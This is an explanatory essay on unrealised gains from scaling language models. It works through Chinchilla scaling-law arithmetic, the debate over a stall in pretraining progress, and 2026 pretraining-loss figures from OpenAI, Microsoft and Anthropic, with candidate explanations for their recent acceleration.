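# Unrealised gains from scaling generative AI and what they mean for near-term forecasts

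## What the claim says and the scaling laws behind it

A large language model is a program that produces text, code and other output by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since about 2020, developers have improved these models largely by increasing the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training text and the computation spent on training. Some researchers and forecasters hold that much of the benefit of this scaling has yet to appear. In its simplest form, the claim is that applying existing methods at a larger scale, or more fully at the current scale, would produce more capable systems than any now finished or available, with no new ideas required.

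People who make this claim mean at least four different things by it:

1. Larger training runs than any so far would still pay.
2. Developers have bought computing power that has not yet gone into a finished model.
3. Trained models can do more than anyone currently draws out of them.
4. Finished models exist that their developers have not released, or that people have and barely use.

Larger training runs, idle chips and untapped abilities in existing models all affect forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but on different timescales. Larger runs take years of building and spending. Idle chips that have already been delivered matter mostly for the next model or two. Untapped abilities can emerge at any time, because elicitation, the work of drawing them out, may take only a better prompt, a new tool or a little extra training.

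Underuse of existing models is a separate issue. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines a "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them, and its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) extends the term to the value that people, businesses and countries fail to capture. OpenAI's evidence is that, on one ChatGPT plan, subscribers at the 95th percentile used seven times as much model reasoning as the median subscriber. This is a rough proxy, since heavy users may have harder questions. More importantly, the gap could close completely without any model improving, so it belongs in forecasts of productivity and hardly at all in forecasts of capability.

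A forecast of what the public can use in six months should count unreleased models, but a forecast of what AI can do at all should not count them as future progress, because that progress has already happened.

### Training stages and yardsticks

Developers build a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text and code. The result is the base model. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems with checkable answers, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The stages after pretraining used to be a small addition, but according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), they have begun to match and overtake pretraining in the computation they use.

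A trained model uses computation each time it answers or acts. Developers can increase this inference compute by letting the model reason for longer or try a problem many times. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes pretraining as giving the model knowledge, later training as letting it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software as letting it apply that knowledge.

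Measuring the result is awkward because benchmarks, the standard tests of the field, wear out. Models reach the top of most of them within years or even months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked around this with a method that also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for comparing models of different years. The method gives each model an ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then assumes

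expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, a computer can solve for all the abilities and difficulties at once, and models that never took the same test end up on one scale. Ability is not really one number, as Ho and colleagues readily grant. In their own data Anthropic's Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

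A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes at a stated success rate. A one-hour horizon at 50% means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself runs. Ho and colleagues found that their ability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and that each additional unit of ability multiplied the horizon by about 40. GPT-5 scores about one unit above GPT-4 on their scale.

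### Loss on one sentence

Scaling laws concern neither of these yardsticks. They describe the loss, which is the quantity that pretraining pushes down. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Treat each word as one token and make up some probabilities. After "I", the model gives "really" a probability of 0.05. After "I really", it gives "like" 0.20. After "I really like", it gives "chocolate" 0.02. The loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of each:

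(3.00 + 1.61 + 3.91) / 3 = 2.84.

If a better model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.04, the average would fall to 2.61 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. This average is also called log-perplexity.

No model could bring this loss to zero, because many words can follow "I really like" and the preceding text doesn't determine which one the writer chose. The part of the loss that comes from this uncertainty is called the irreducible loss. The rest is the reducible loss, which is the only part that scaling can reduce.

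### The law and what it gives for tenfold compute

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They fitted the final loss L with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the penalty for finite size: a network with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor even after perfect training. B/D^β is the penalty for stopping after a finite amount of text.

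The constants in the 2022 paper were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart, refitted the formula and got

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, as the team later confirmed, and rounding in the printed paper added to the error. The original constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the refit implies about 20, which agrees with the other two methods in the 2022 paper and with the model the team built. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in various ways and found that its advice still held.

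*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates training compute, C, from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the network to adjust the parameters takes about four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND.

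With C fixed, a developer who trains a bigger model must train it on less text. The loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β, because shifting a little compute from one to the other no longer helps. At that split, N grows roughly as C^0.51 and D as C^0.49, and both penalties shrink as C to the power −αβ/(α+β). With the refitted constants, αβ/(α+β) is 0.3478 × 0.3658 / 0.7136 = 0.178. Since 10^−0.178 is 0.66, tenfold compute removes about 34% of the reducible loss. The original constants, unrounded, would give 30%, so "about a third" holds for both sets of constants.

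A real starting point makes this concrete. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team built to test the law, has 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ operations and sits almost exactly on the best split. From there the refitted formula gives:

| Training compute (operations) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall from the row above |
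| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 | – |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 228 billion | 4.3 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 742 billion | 13 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 trillion | 41 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 | 0.023 |

Optimists and sceptics can both point to this table. Every tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the remaining reducible loss, so a larger run always helps. But each reduction is smaller than the last and takes ten times as much compute. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, and halving it again takes another factor of 49. Diminishing returns are therefore part of the law, so a sceptic who wants to show that scaling has hit a wall needs losses above the curve, not just smaller improvements than last time. Even a visible bend can mislead, because total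 loss plotted against compute on logarithmic axes flattens as it nears E, although the reducible part is still falling at the predicted rate.

The falls also look tiny. A drop of 0.053 means the model gives the correct next token about 5% more probability on average. The formula does not show whether a user would notice the difference.

The remaining room for improvement is less certain than the size of the next step. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate E with a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of Chinchilla's reducible loss of 0.16, and the original constants would put that loss at 0.23. Every row of the table also lies beyond the sizes in the fit, which stopped at about 16 billion parameters, and the formula assumes an unlimited supply of fresh text. The shape of the formula is also open to revision. *Skaling* (2026) keeps the Chinchilla exponents but combines the size and data terms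 as Kaplan's team did. On one large set of training runs, its prediction error for models bigger than those in the fit was about a third of the Chinchilla form's. The two forms did about equally well for the farthest extrapolations on the same full set.

Two departures from the best split of compute matter for unrealised gains. The first is Gopher, which DeepMind trained before Chinchilla with about the same compute, using 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. The refitted formula gives Gopher a reducible loss of about 0.18, against 0.16 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. Developers could have had this gain earlier with the same compute by dividing it differently.

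Since then developers have deliberately moved off the best split in the other direction, training smaller models on far more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that twenty tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that serves a model to many users also pays for every answer. If Chinchilla's compute were spent on a quarter of the parameters and four times the tokens, the reducible loss would be 0.177, no better than a best-split run would reach with half the compute, but each token of output would cost about a quarter as much. Developers therefore leave some of the loss that scale could remove, because removing it would make the product too expensive to run.

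### From hardware overhang to blessings of scale

The idea that AI has unused potential is older than language models, and at first it was about hardware. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg summarised a talk given with Carl Shulman, which argued that if software is the bottleneck, computers will keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the right program. The later they find it, the more computing power will be available to run it and the more abrupt the consequences will be. If they find it early, the consequences will be slower and more predictable. The phrase "hardware overhang" appears in *future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011), a blog post that quotes a prediction that the first AI would probably run on a machine several orders of magnitude faster than it needed. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defined the term as a situation in which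 enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone writes the software.

In all of these, the missing ingredient is an algorithm. The scaling laws of 2020 suggested instead that a good enough algorithm already existed and that the missing ingredient was the willingness to pay for scale. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a smooth power of model size, data and compute, with some trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by 5%, and using ten times the compute cut it by about 11%. They saw no sign of the trend ending, though they noted that the loss must level off before it reaches zero.

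That 11% is compatible with the much smaller 2.7% fall in total loss between the first two rows of the table. Kaplan's team fitted a pure power law, without E, at small scales where most of the reducible loss remained. At about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, well inside their range, the later formula also gives a fall of roughly 12% per tenfold increase in compute. The match is only approximate because the two studies used different text and tokens.

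GPT-3 followed, with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. The essayist who writes as Gwern had expected the curves to bend by about 100 billion and reported that they had not. *The Scaling Hypothesis* uses the phrase "blessings of scale" for the general pattern in which problems that seem to need clever architectures go away when the same simple network gets bigger and sees more data. Its main evidence was GPT-3's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed into it. Gwern judged that the gains so far were "not even half way there" in terms of loss, and thought the bottleneck was now people, because the hardware existed but few organisations believed in using it.

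In the essay, Gwern writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second appears to be in nats. GPT-2's loss is 2.3 in nats, so the drop is about a quarter. If anything, this correction helps Gwern's case, because a smaller improvement in prediction brought the same jump in ability.

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out that loss is predictable but specific abilities are not, and that developers and users may not know most of what a finished model can do until someone happens to give it the right input. In his follow-up of the same year, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern complained that people were still using the models in "extremely dumb ways" and expected large gains from better prompting and from training models on their own best answers.

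The word "overhang" has come to mean different things, so two people who agree that there is a large overhang may be making different claims. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *taboo compute overhang* proposed reserving the word for how much the largest training runs could quickly grow. The same site's entry on *computing overhang* applies the term to new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently, and OpenAI uses "overhang" for the gap in use.

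Nathan Lambert's version of the argument concedes a good deal to the sceptics. He published *Scaling realities* in his newsletter, Interconnects, before GPT-5 came out, when the press was reporting that the newest models had disappointed their makers. Lambert argued that scaling still worked in the technical sense that more compute lowered the loss, but that OpenAI and others had oversold it, because the average user was noticing less and less improvement. In his view, chat had become good enough that it was hard to imagine a better chat model, and a bigger model might not be what such a product needed.

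Lambert concluded from this that there was a "huge capability overhang", meaning both that existing models can do many things that nobody has discovered or that nobody knows other people would value, and that further scaling will keep making models technically better, though nobody can tell beforehand what that will unlock. This is a judgement from someone close to the work, based partly on what people inside the laboratories had said, and Lambert did not quantify "huge". The claim's weakest point is that nobody has measured the undiscovered abilities. Better evidence has since appeared on the narrower question of the loss. Raschka took the figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 as confirmation that pretraining had not levelled off.

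### More gains, and enough gains

The claim that more gains remain is much weaker than the claim that scale alone reaches human-level AI, but people often present evidence for the first as evidence for the second. The weaker claim requires only that the next few increases in scale lower the loss and bring some useful ability. The stronger one requires the improvement to reach every ability that matters before money, chips or text run out. The scaling formula doesn't give the point at which a model would match a person, and its E term is a property of the text.

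Gwern's "strong scaling hypothesis" is the bolder claim that, given an architecture that scales, training ever larger networks will produce ever more sophisticated behaviour. Gwern still thought that a further hundredfold to thousandfold increase over GPT-3 would leave the loss short of human level. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, an early sceptical essay, separates the two claims. It lists "loss scaling will continue" as only the first step in the enthusiast's argument, and predicts that people will make wonderful things with bigger models that will still not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. That forecast has held up poorly. By late 2024 OpenAI's o1 had passed the accuracy of people with PhDs on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. But o1 used RL and long reasoning on top of pretraining, so its success is little evidence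 that bigger base models would have been enough.

Developers also separate the claims. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that compute, data and algorithmic efficiency can plausibly keep growing at recent rates until about 2030. It finds only "reasonable support", with some uncertainty, for the claim that this growth will keep producing meaningful gains in capability. The paper separately assumes that nobody knows when human-level systems might arrive. *From AGI to ASI* expects human-level AI to require some advances on current methods, of kinds that large research communities are already pursuing. Someone can hold that view and still expect the next tenfold increase in compute to improve capability. A forecast for the next one to three years needs only the weaker claim that more compute will bring further gains, along with some idea of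 how much compute will be added and how much capability will improve with each increase.

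## What pretraining results from 2022 to 2026 show

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, contained one of the last loss curves that a leading developer published for years. The company's researchers fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and used it to predict almost exactly the loss GPT-4 would reach on a sample of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI published nothing comparable until November 2026. In between, people arguing about whether pretraining had stalled had to rely on press reports and the products themselves.

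### Orion and GPT-4.5

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A few days later Bloomberg reported that new models at Google and Anthropic were also falling short of the companies' hopes. The Wall Street Journal reported in December that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs for Orion, each taking months, and had run into new problems each time.

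These reports did not make clear what had gone wrong. The loss may have been higher than the scaling curve predicted, because of a fault in training, a shortage of good text or a limit to the law itself, or it may have fallen as predicted without the people who tried the model finding it much more useful. Only a higher loss than predicted would count against the scaling laws.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model giant and expensive and warned that it would not crush benchmarks. It cost 15 to 30 times as much per token as GPT-4o, the company's standard model, and OpenAI withdrew it from its API that July. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder who had left the company, estimated that pretraining GPT-4.5 took roughly ten times as much compute as pretraining GPT-4. He found everything a little better, but in ways that were hard to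 point to.

### The sceptics and the replies

Ilya Sutskever's view carried the most weight, because as OpenAI's chief scientist he had been one of the main advocates of scaling. He told Reuters in November 2024 that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later he told a machine-learning conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. In a November 2025 interview he called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an "age of research", only with bigger computers. He also rejected the claim that scale is enough while still expecting further gains from it, saying that a hundredfold increase would certainly make a difference but that he did not believe it would transform everything.

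Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disputed only the claim that scale is enough. He argued that bigger language models would not reach human-level AI because they lack a model of the physical world and the ability to plan. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had written in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", went further. He took the Orion reports as confirmation that language models had reached diminishing returns, which the optimists' own scaling law also predicts.

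The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful case in June 2024, before the Orion reports. They argued that scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next token, but that no law predicts which abilities come with better guesses. They also expected developers to run short of text and to prefer smaller, cheaper models. When the press turned pessimistic that winter, they said it was premature to declare scaling dead and advised readers to distrust industry leaders' forecasts, whether optimistic or pessimistic. Their expectation about smaller models held up well in 2024 and 2025.

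Altman replied to the reports, "there is no wall". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an interview that month that at every stage since he began working on scaling, he had heard reasons why it must stop. He expected it to continue, though he said nobody could be sure. Neither offered any loss figures. In November 2025 Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited Gemini 3 partly to better pretraining and said there were no walls in sight. He was promoting a new product, but his statement also suggested that whatever had held OpenAI back was not affecting every lab.

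Overall progress didn't slow in the meantime. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons by 40% that October. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and the turn to reinforcement learning. Anyone who inferred from Orion that AI progress was about to stall would therefore have been badly wrong, even if the reports about pretraining were entirely correct.

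### The loss figures of late 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, giving the loss of 13 of its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. All were measured on the same sample of internal code, which OpenAI keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The blogger thezvi pointed out that GPT-5.2, which came almost three years after GPT-4, had about the same loss as GPT-4. The improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and within months OpenAI's models were below 0.8.

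Within days, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported a loss of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 base model and said it was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Losses usually can't be compared between companies because each has its own test data and its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. In this case, OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test sample, and Microsoft's model uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's.

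Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, was the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. The article shows loss falling over time for Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's. Kaplan mainly considered Pachocki's proposal to use loss to set limits on AI development. He doubted that this would work well, because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing the loss of its base model.

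IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on that article, gives several of the comparisons behind this doubt. The capability scores in the table come from a version of the ECI that Anthropic uses internally.

| Model | Year | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 0.904 | 127 |
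| o1 | 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| MAI-2 (Microsoft) | 2026 | 0.819 | – |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 2026 | about 0.76 | – |

Capability rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. For about two years, most of the visible progress therefore came from what developers did after pretraining.

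GPT-4.5 looks better in this table than it did to customers. The fair comparison is with GPT-4o, since neither model reasons at length before it answers. GPT-4.5 is ten points ahead, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead over 3.5, so the larger run did bring a gain. Its reception suffered because it came out after o1, which had gained more than ten points from reinforcement learning on a base model no better than GPT-4o's.

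Even so, the loss fell less than it should have. Later models reached 0.76 on the same sample, so the irreducible loss is probably no higher than that, and GPT-4 had at least 0.15 of reducible loss left. If GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's compute, the loss should have fallen by about a third of this, or 0.05, under the law from the previous section. It fell by 0.034. If the irreducible loss is 0.6, the fall should have been about 0.10, three times the actual one. This rough estimate suggests that something went wrong with the run, and not just that users were hard to impress.

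### Why a faster fall is surprising

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss figures, letting the slope change once. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

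The factor of seven depends heavily on the flat stretch. Nearly all of the fall before 2026 happened between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other. The loss fell by 0.08 between them, a rate at least half the new one. Adding a third line would fit the record better, giving a quick fall at the start, almost three flat years and another quick fall at the end. We would then need to explain both why the loss stopped falling and why it started falling again.

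Standard scaling laws would lead one to expect a gradual slowdown. Suppose that a developer's effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods, grows by the same factor every year. The law then removes the same share of the reducible loss every year, so the yearly fall shrinks. If R is the reducible loss and g is the number of tenfold increases in effective compute per year, the refitted exponent of 0.178 gives

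yearly fall in loss ≈ 0.41 × g × R.

R was smaller in 2026 than in 2023. For the fall to speed up sevenfold, g therefore had to rise more than sevenfold.

The effective compute needed for the recent fall in loss depends on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code, which the company says it doesn't know. The next table gives estimates for three possible values. They rely on an exponent fitted to general text and much smaller models, so only their orders of magnitude are meaningful.

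| Assumed irreducible loss | Effective compute needed to go from 0.90 to 0.76 | Effective compute needed to go from 0.99 to 0.76 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 11 times | 35 times |
| 0.6 | 34 times | 150 times |
| 0.7 | 860 times | 6,900 times |

The loss of OpenAI's models fell from 0.90 to 0.76 in less than a year. If the irreducible loss is 0.5 or 0.6, that drop requires a large increase in effective compute, but a believable one for a company whose pretraining had stalled. If the irreducible loss is 0.7, the required increase is hard to believe, so either the exponent is wrong for code or something other than scale and efficiency lowered the loss.

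The last column covers about four years. Common estimates put the growth in training compute for leading models at four- to fivefold a year, or roughly 250 to 600 times over four years. Unless the irreducible loss is close to 0.7, that growth would have been enough to lower the loss from GPT-3.5's level to 0.76 without any improvement in methods. Over the whole period, then, OpenAI's loss fell no faster than the scaling law allows. Much of the improvement came late, as one would expect if the gains of 2024 and 2025 had been delayed and then arrived together.

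### Failed runs, stored-up research and unused compute

The most complete account of such a delay is *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong. It starts from the widespread belief that OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In this account, the company then fixed the problem with a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI then had more computing power than its earlier models had used, and could make several larger runs in quick succession. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, and five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, so there was time for this.

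gw offers this as the explanation that others have to beat, without claiming to know it is true, and faults METR for leaving it out of its analysis. There is decent support for it. The Wall Street Journal's report of troubled runs dates from 2024, long before anyone had an acceleration to explain. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, wrote in late 2025 that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed new model since GPT-4o. Outside estimates also had GPT-5 using less training compute than GPT-4.5. Much of the flat stretch therefore consists of models in which OpenAI did not apply more scale, and their losses are poor evidence about what more scale would have done.

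The two parts of gw's account would affect the loss differently. Putting two years of research into one model would produce a single drop, after which the loss should fall at its old pace. That alone doesn't explain the continued fall from Spud to GPT-6.2, but successive increases in compute would.

In a footnote to Pachocki's post, OpenAI gives a similar explanation, attributing most of the acceleration to long-running investments in research and computing power, and a smaller share to automation. This is the best testimony available, because OpenAI knows what went into the models. But OpenAI also has some interest in presenting the fall as the result of patient investment, and the footnote doesn't separate the contribution of research from that of compute, which is the distinction that matters most here.

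Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far less, according to IT之家's report on Kaplan's article. A company can evidently stay at the front of the field without enormous training runs. That doesn't show what OpenAI did, but it makes it more plausible that better methods and data, and not only compute, played a large role.

### More code in the training data

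OpenAI measures loss on a sample of code. If it raised the share of code in its training data, this loss would fall even if the model became no better at predicting anything else. Raschka lists the amount of code in the training mix among the unglamorous choices that may still yield pretraining gains. OpenAI acknowledges that loss on code is a poor guide to the abilities of its oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what they were trained on.

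Changing the training data, for example by adding code, can also lower the irreducible loss in the scaling law. The fitted value is the loss that one data recipe approaches as it is scaled up, and a model trained on little code may never learn some of the regularities of code. If adding code does lower this floor, the calculations above, which assume a single fixed floor, overstate the necessary growth in effective compute.

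Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran into this problem when they trained small models on every combination of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data differed, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on one fixed dataset. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better methods reduced it 3.7-fold. Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for big models, which have capacity to spare. Still, the size of the data effect makes it likely that some of OpenAI's improvement came from better data.

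Microsoft's MAI-2 also reached a 2026 level on the same sample, which rules out the simplest version of the worry, that OpenAI's models do well because similar internal code got into their training. The models could still be doing well because of a general shift towards training on code, which Microsoft may have made too.

The mathematics results are weak evidence that the improvement goes beyond code. They began when OpenAI moved to the model with a loss of about 0.76, but reinforcement learning and longer reasoning could have contributed as much as the better base model. A series of losses on ordinary prose would be far more informative. If those losses also began falling faster in early 2026, a shift towards code could explain at most part of the change.

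### Help from AI

AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's study of Anthropic found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The same explanation could plausibly apply to OpenAI's losses.

AI's help probably explains little of the start of the acceleration. A model released in February or March 2026 after a training run of three or four months had its main design settled by autumn 2025, and the research behind it began earlier. The AI tools of that period helped with programming, but OpenAI attributes only the smaller share of the acceleration to automation. It reports "meaningful design contributions" from AI for its most recent models, so AI's help probably explains more of the latest results. Unlike a backlog,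 that help could grow. Pachocki considers it conceivable that AI will bring an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics.

### Tokenizers and a small sample

According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord, who is sceptical about the returns to scaling, worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible, and mentions two weaknesses: OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and OpenAI admits that the held-out sample is small.

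The tokenizer matters because OpenAI reports loss per token. Suppose GPT-4 cuts a file into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.91, for a total loss of 910. A new tokenizer with a larger vocabulary cuts the same file into 970 longer tokens. A model that predicts the file equally well still has a total loss of 910, but its loss per token is 0.938. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the early models look better relative to the later ones than they were.

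A correction of that size would make the flat stretch look milder and reduce METR's factor of seven. GPT-4o's improvement on GPT-4 would grow from 0.006 to 0.034, and GPT-4.5's from 0.034 to 0.062, which is about what the scaling law gives if the irreducible loss is just below 0.76. The drop in 2026 would remain unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again at that point, and Suleyman's statement that Microsoft uses the same tokenizer doesn't suggest that it did.

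A small sample is less of a problem here because every model is scored on the same code. An unusually easy or difficult file shifts all the losses in the same direction, so its effect mostly cancels out when one compares models. Chance could produce one misleading point, but it is unlikely to produce a steady decline across several models. The sample could still be unrepresentative, for instance if it over-represents a style of programming that recent training data happens to cover well.

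METR plots models by release date, which also distorts the trend because the time between finishing a model and releasing it varies. If OpenAI held back some models in 2025 and hurried others out in 2026, fairly even progress inside the company would look like a stall followed by rapid progress.

### Which of these are delayed gains from scale

Compute that OpenAI owned but had not yet used to train a successful base model is the clearest case of an unrealised gain from scale. Fixing a failed large run also counts, as long as the fix was engineering and the gain was one the scaling law already predicted. The gains from two years of stored-up research came from new ideas, but those ideas existed by 2025, so a forecaster who knew of them could have predicted a jump. More code in the data and help from AI can both be real improvements, but they are not gains from scale.

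Research and scale are also harder to separate than this suggests, because some methods help only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how a company could separate them. A 2025 model takes 10²⁵ operations to train, and a 2026 model takes 3 × 10²⁵. Matching the newer model with the old methods would take 10²⁶, so effective compute grew tenfold. Dividing by the threefold increase in actual compute leaves a factor of about 3.3 for better methods.

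The company then trains a model with the 2026 methods but only the 2025 amount of compute. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that smaller model, the new methods provide a 2.5-fold gain without any extra compute. The remaining factor of 1.33 appears only when the new methods are used in the larger run. The tenfold gain is thus 3 × 2.5 × 1.33, and a company that had kept its compute fixed would have gained only the factor of 2.5.

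OpenAI could do this for the models on either side of February 2026. The most useful figure would be the loss its 2025 methods reach with the compute it used for GPT-6.2. If that loss is near GPT-6.2's own, the fall came mostly from delayed scaling. If it is near 0.85, most of the fall came from better methods or data. A simpler option, which Raschka asks for, is the same plot with training compute in place of dates. It would show whether compute was flat during the flat stretch, but it couldn't separate better methods from better data. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the file's length in bytes instead of its number of tokens. This would remove the tokenizer problem.

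Without such data, the most likely explanation is that a backlog of compute and research produced most of the fall, with some help from a change in data, and that the measurement exaggerates the contrast with earlier years. If so, the fall should slow once OpenAI has worked through the backlog. If AI's contributions to pretraining research are growing quickly, the fall should instead continue at the same pace or steepen. OpenAI expects more new abilities to emerge at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. On METR's steeper line, the loss drops from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, so results from the next few base models should already support one explanation over the other.

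## How a lower loss turns into new abilities

The loss of OpenAI's base models fell from about 0.91 with GPT-4 to about 0.76 in 2026. That fall of 0.15 raises the probability of the correct next token by only about 16% on average. But the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so over 100 tokens the gain is about 1.16^100, or e^15. This makes a typical 100-token passage of OpenAI's code about three million times more probable under the newer model.

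This calculation is correct, but it is a poor measure of usefulness because the size of the number comes mostly from the length of the passage. Even the difference of 0.006 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o becomes a factor of three million over a passage of 2,500 tokens. A useful model also doesn't need to reproduce a particular passage word for word, since most programming tasks have many acceptable answers. The chance of doing so is negligible for both models (about 3 in 10⁴⁰ for GPT-4 and 1 in 10³³ for the newer one).

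The effect also depends on which tokens improved. The same drop in average loss could be spread evenly over all 100 tokens, or come from five tokens whose probability rises from 2% to 40% while the other 95 stay the same. If those five decide whether the program works, the newer model can do something the older one couldn't. If they only affect the wording of comments, hardly anyone will notice.

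### Small errors over many steps

A better argument for caring about small improvements starts from tasks instead of text. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task with many steps, each of which the model gets right with probability p. If errors are independent and a single error ruins the task, the chance of completing t steps is p^t. The number of steps that the model completes with 50% success is then

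steps = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

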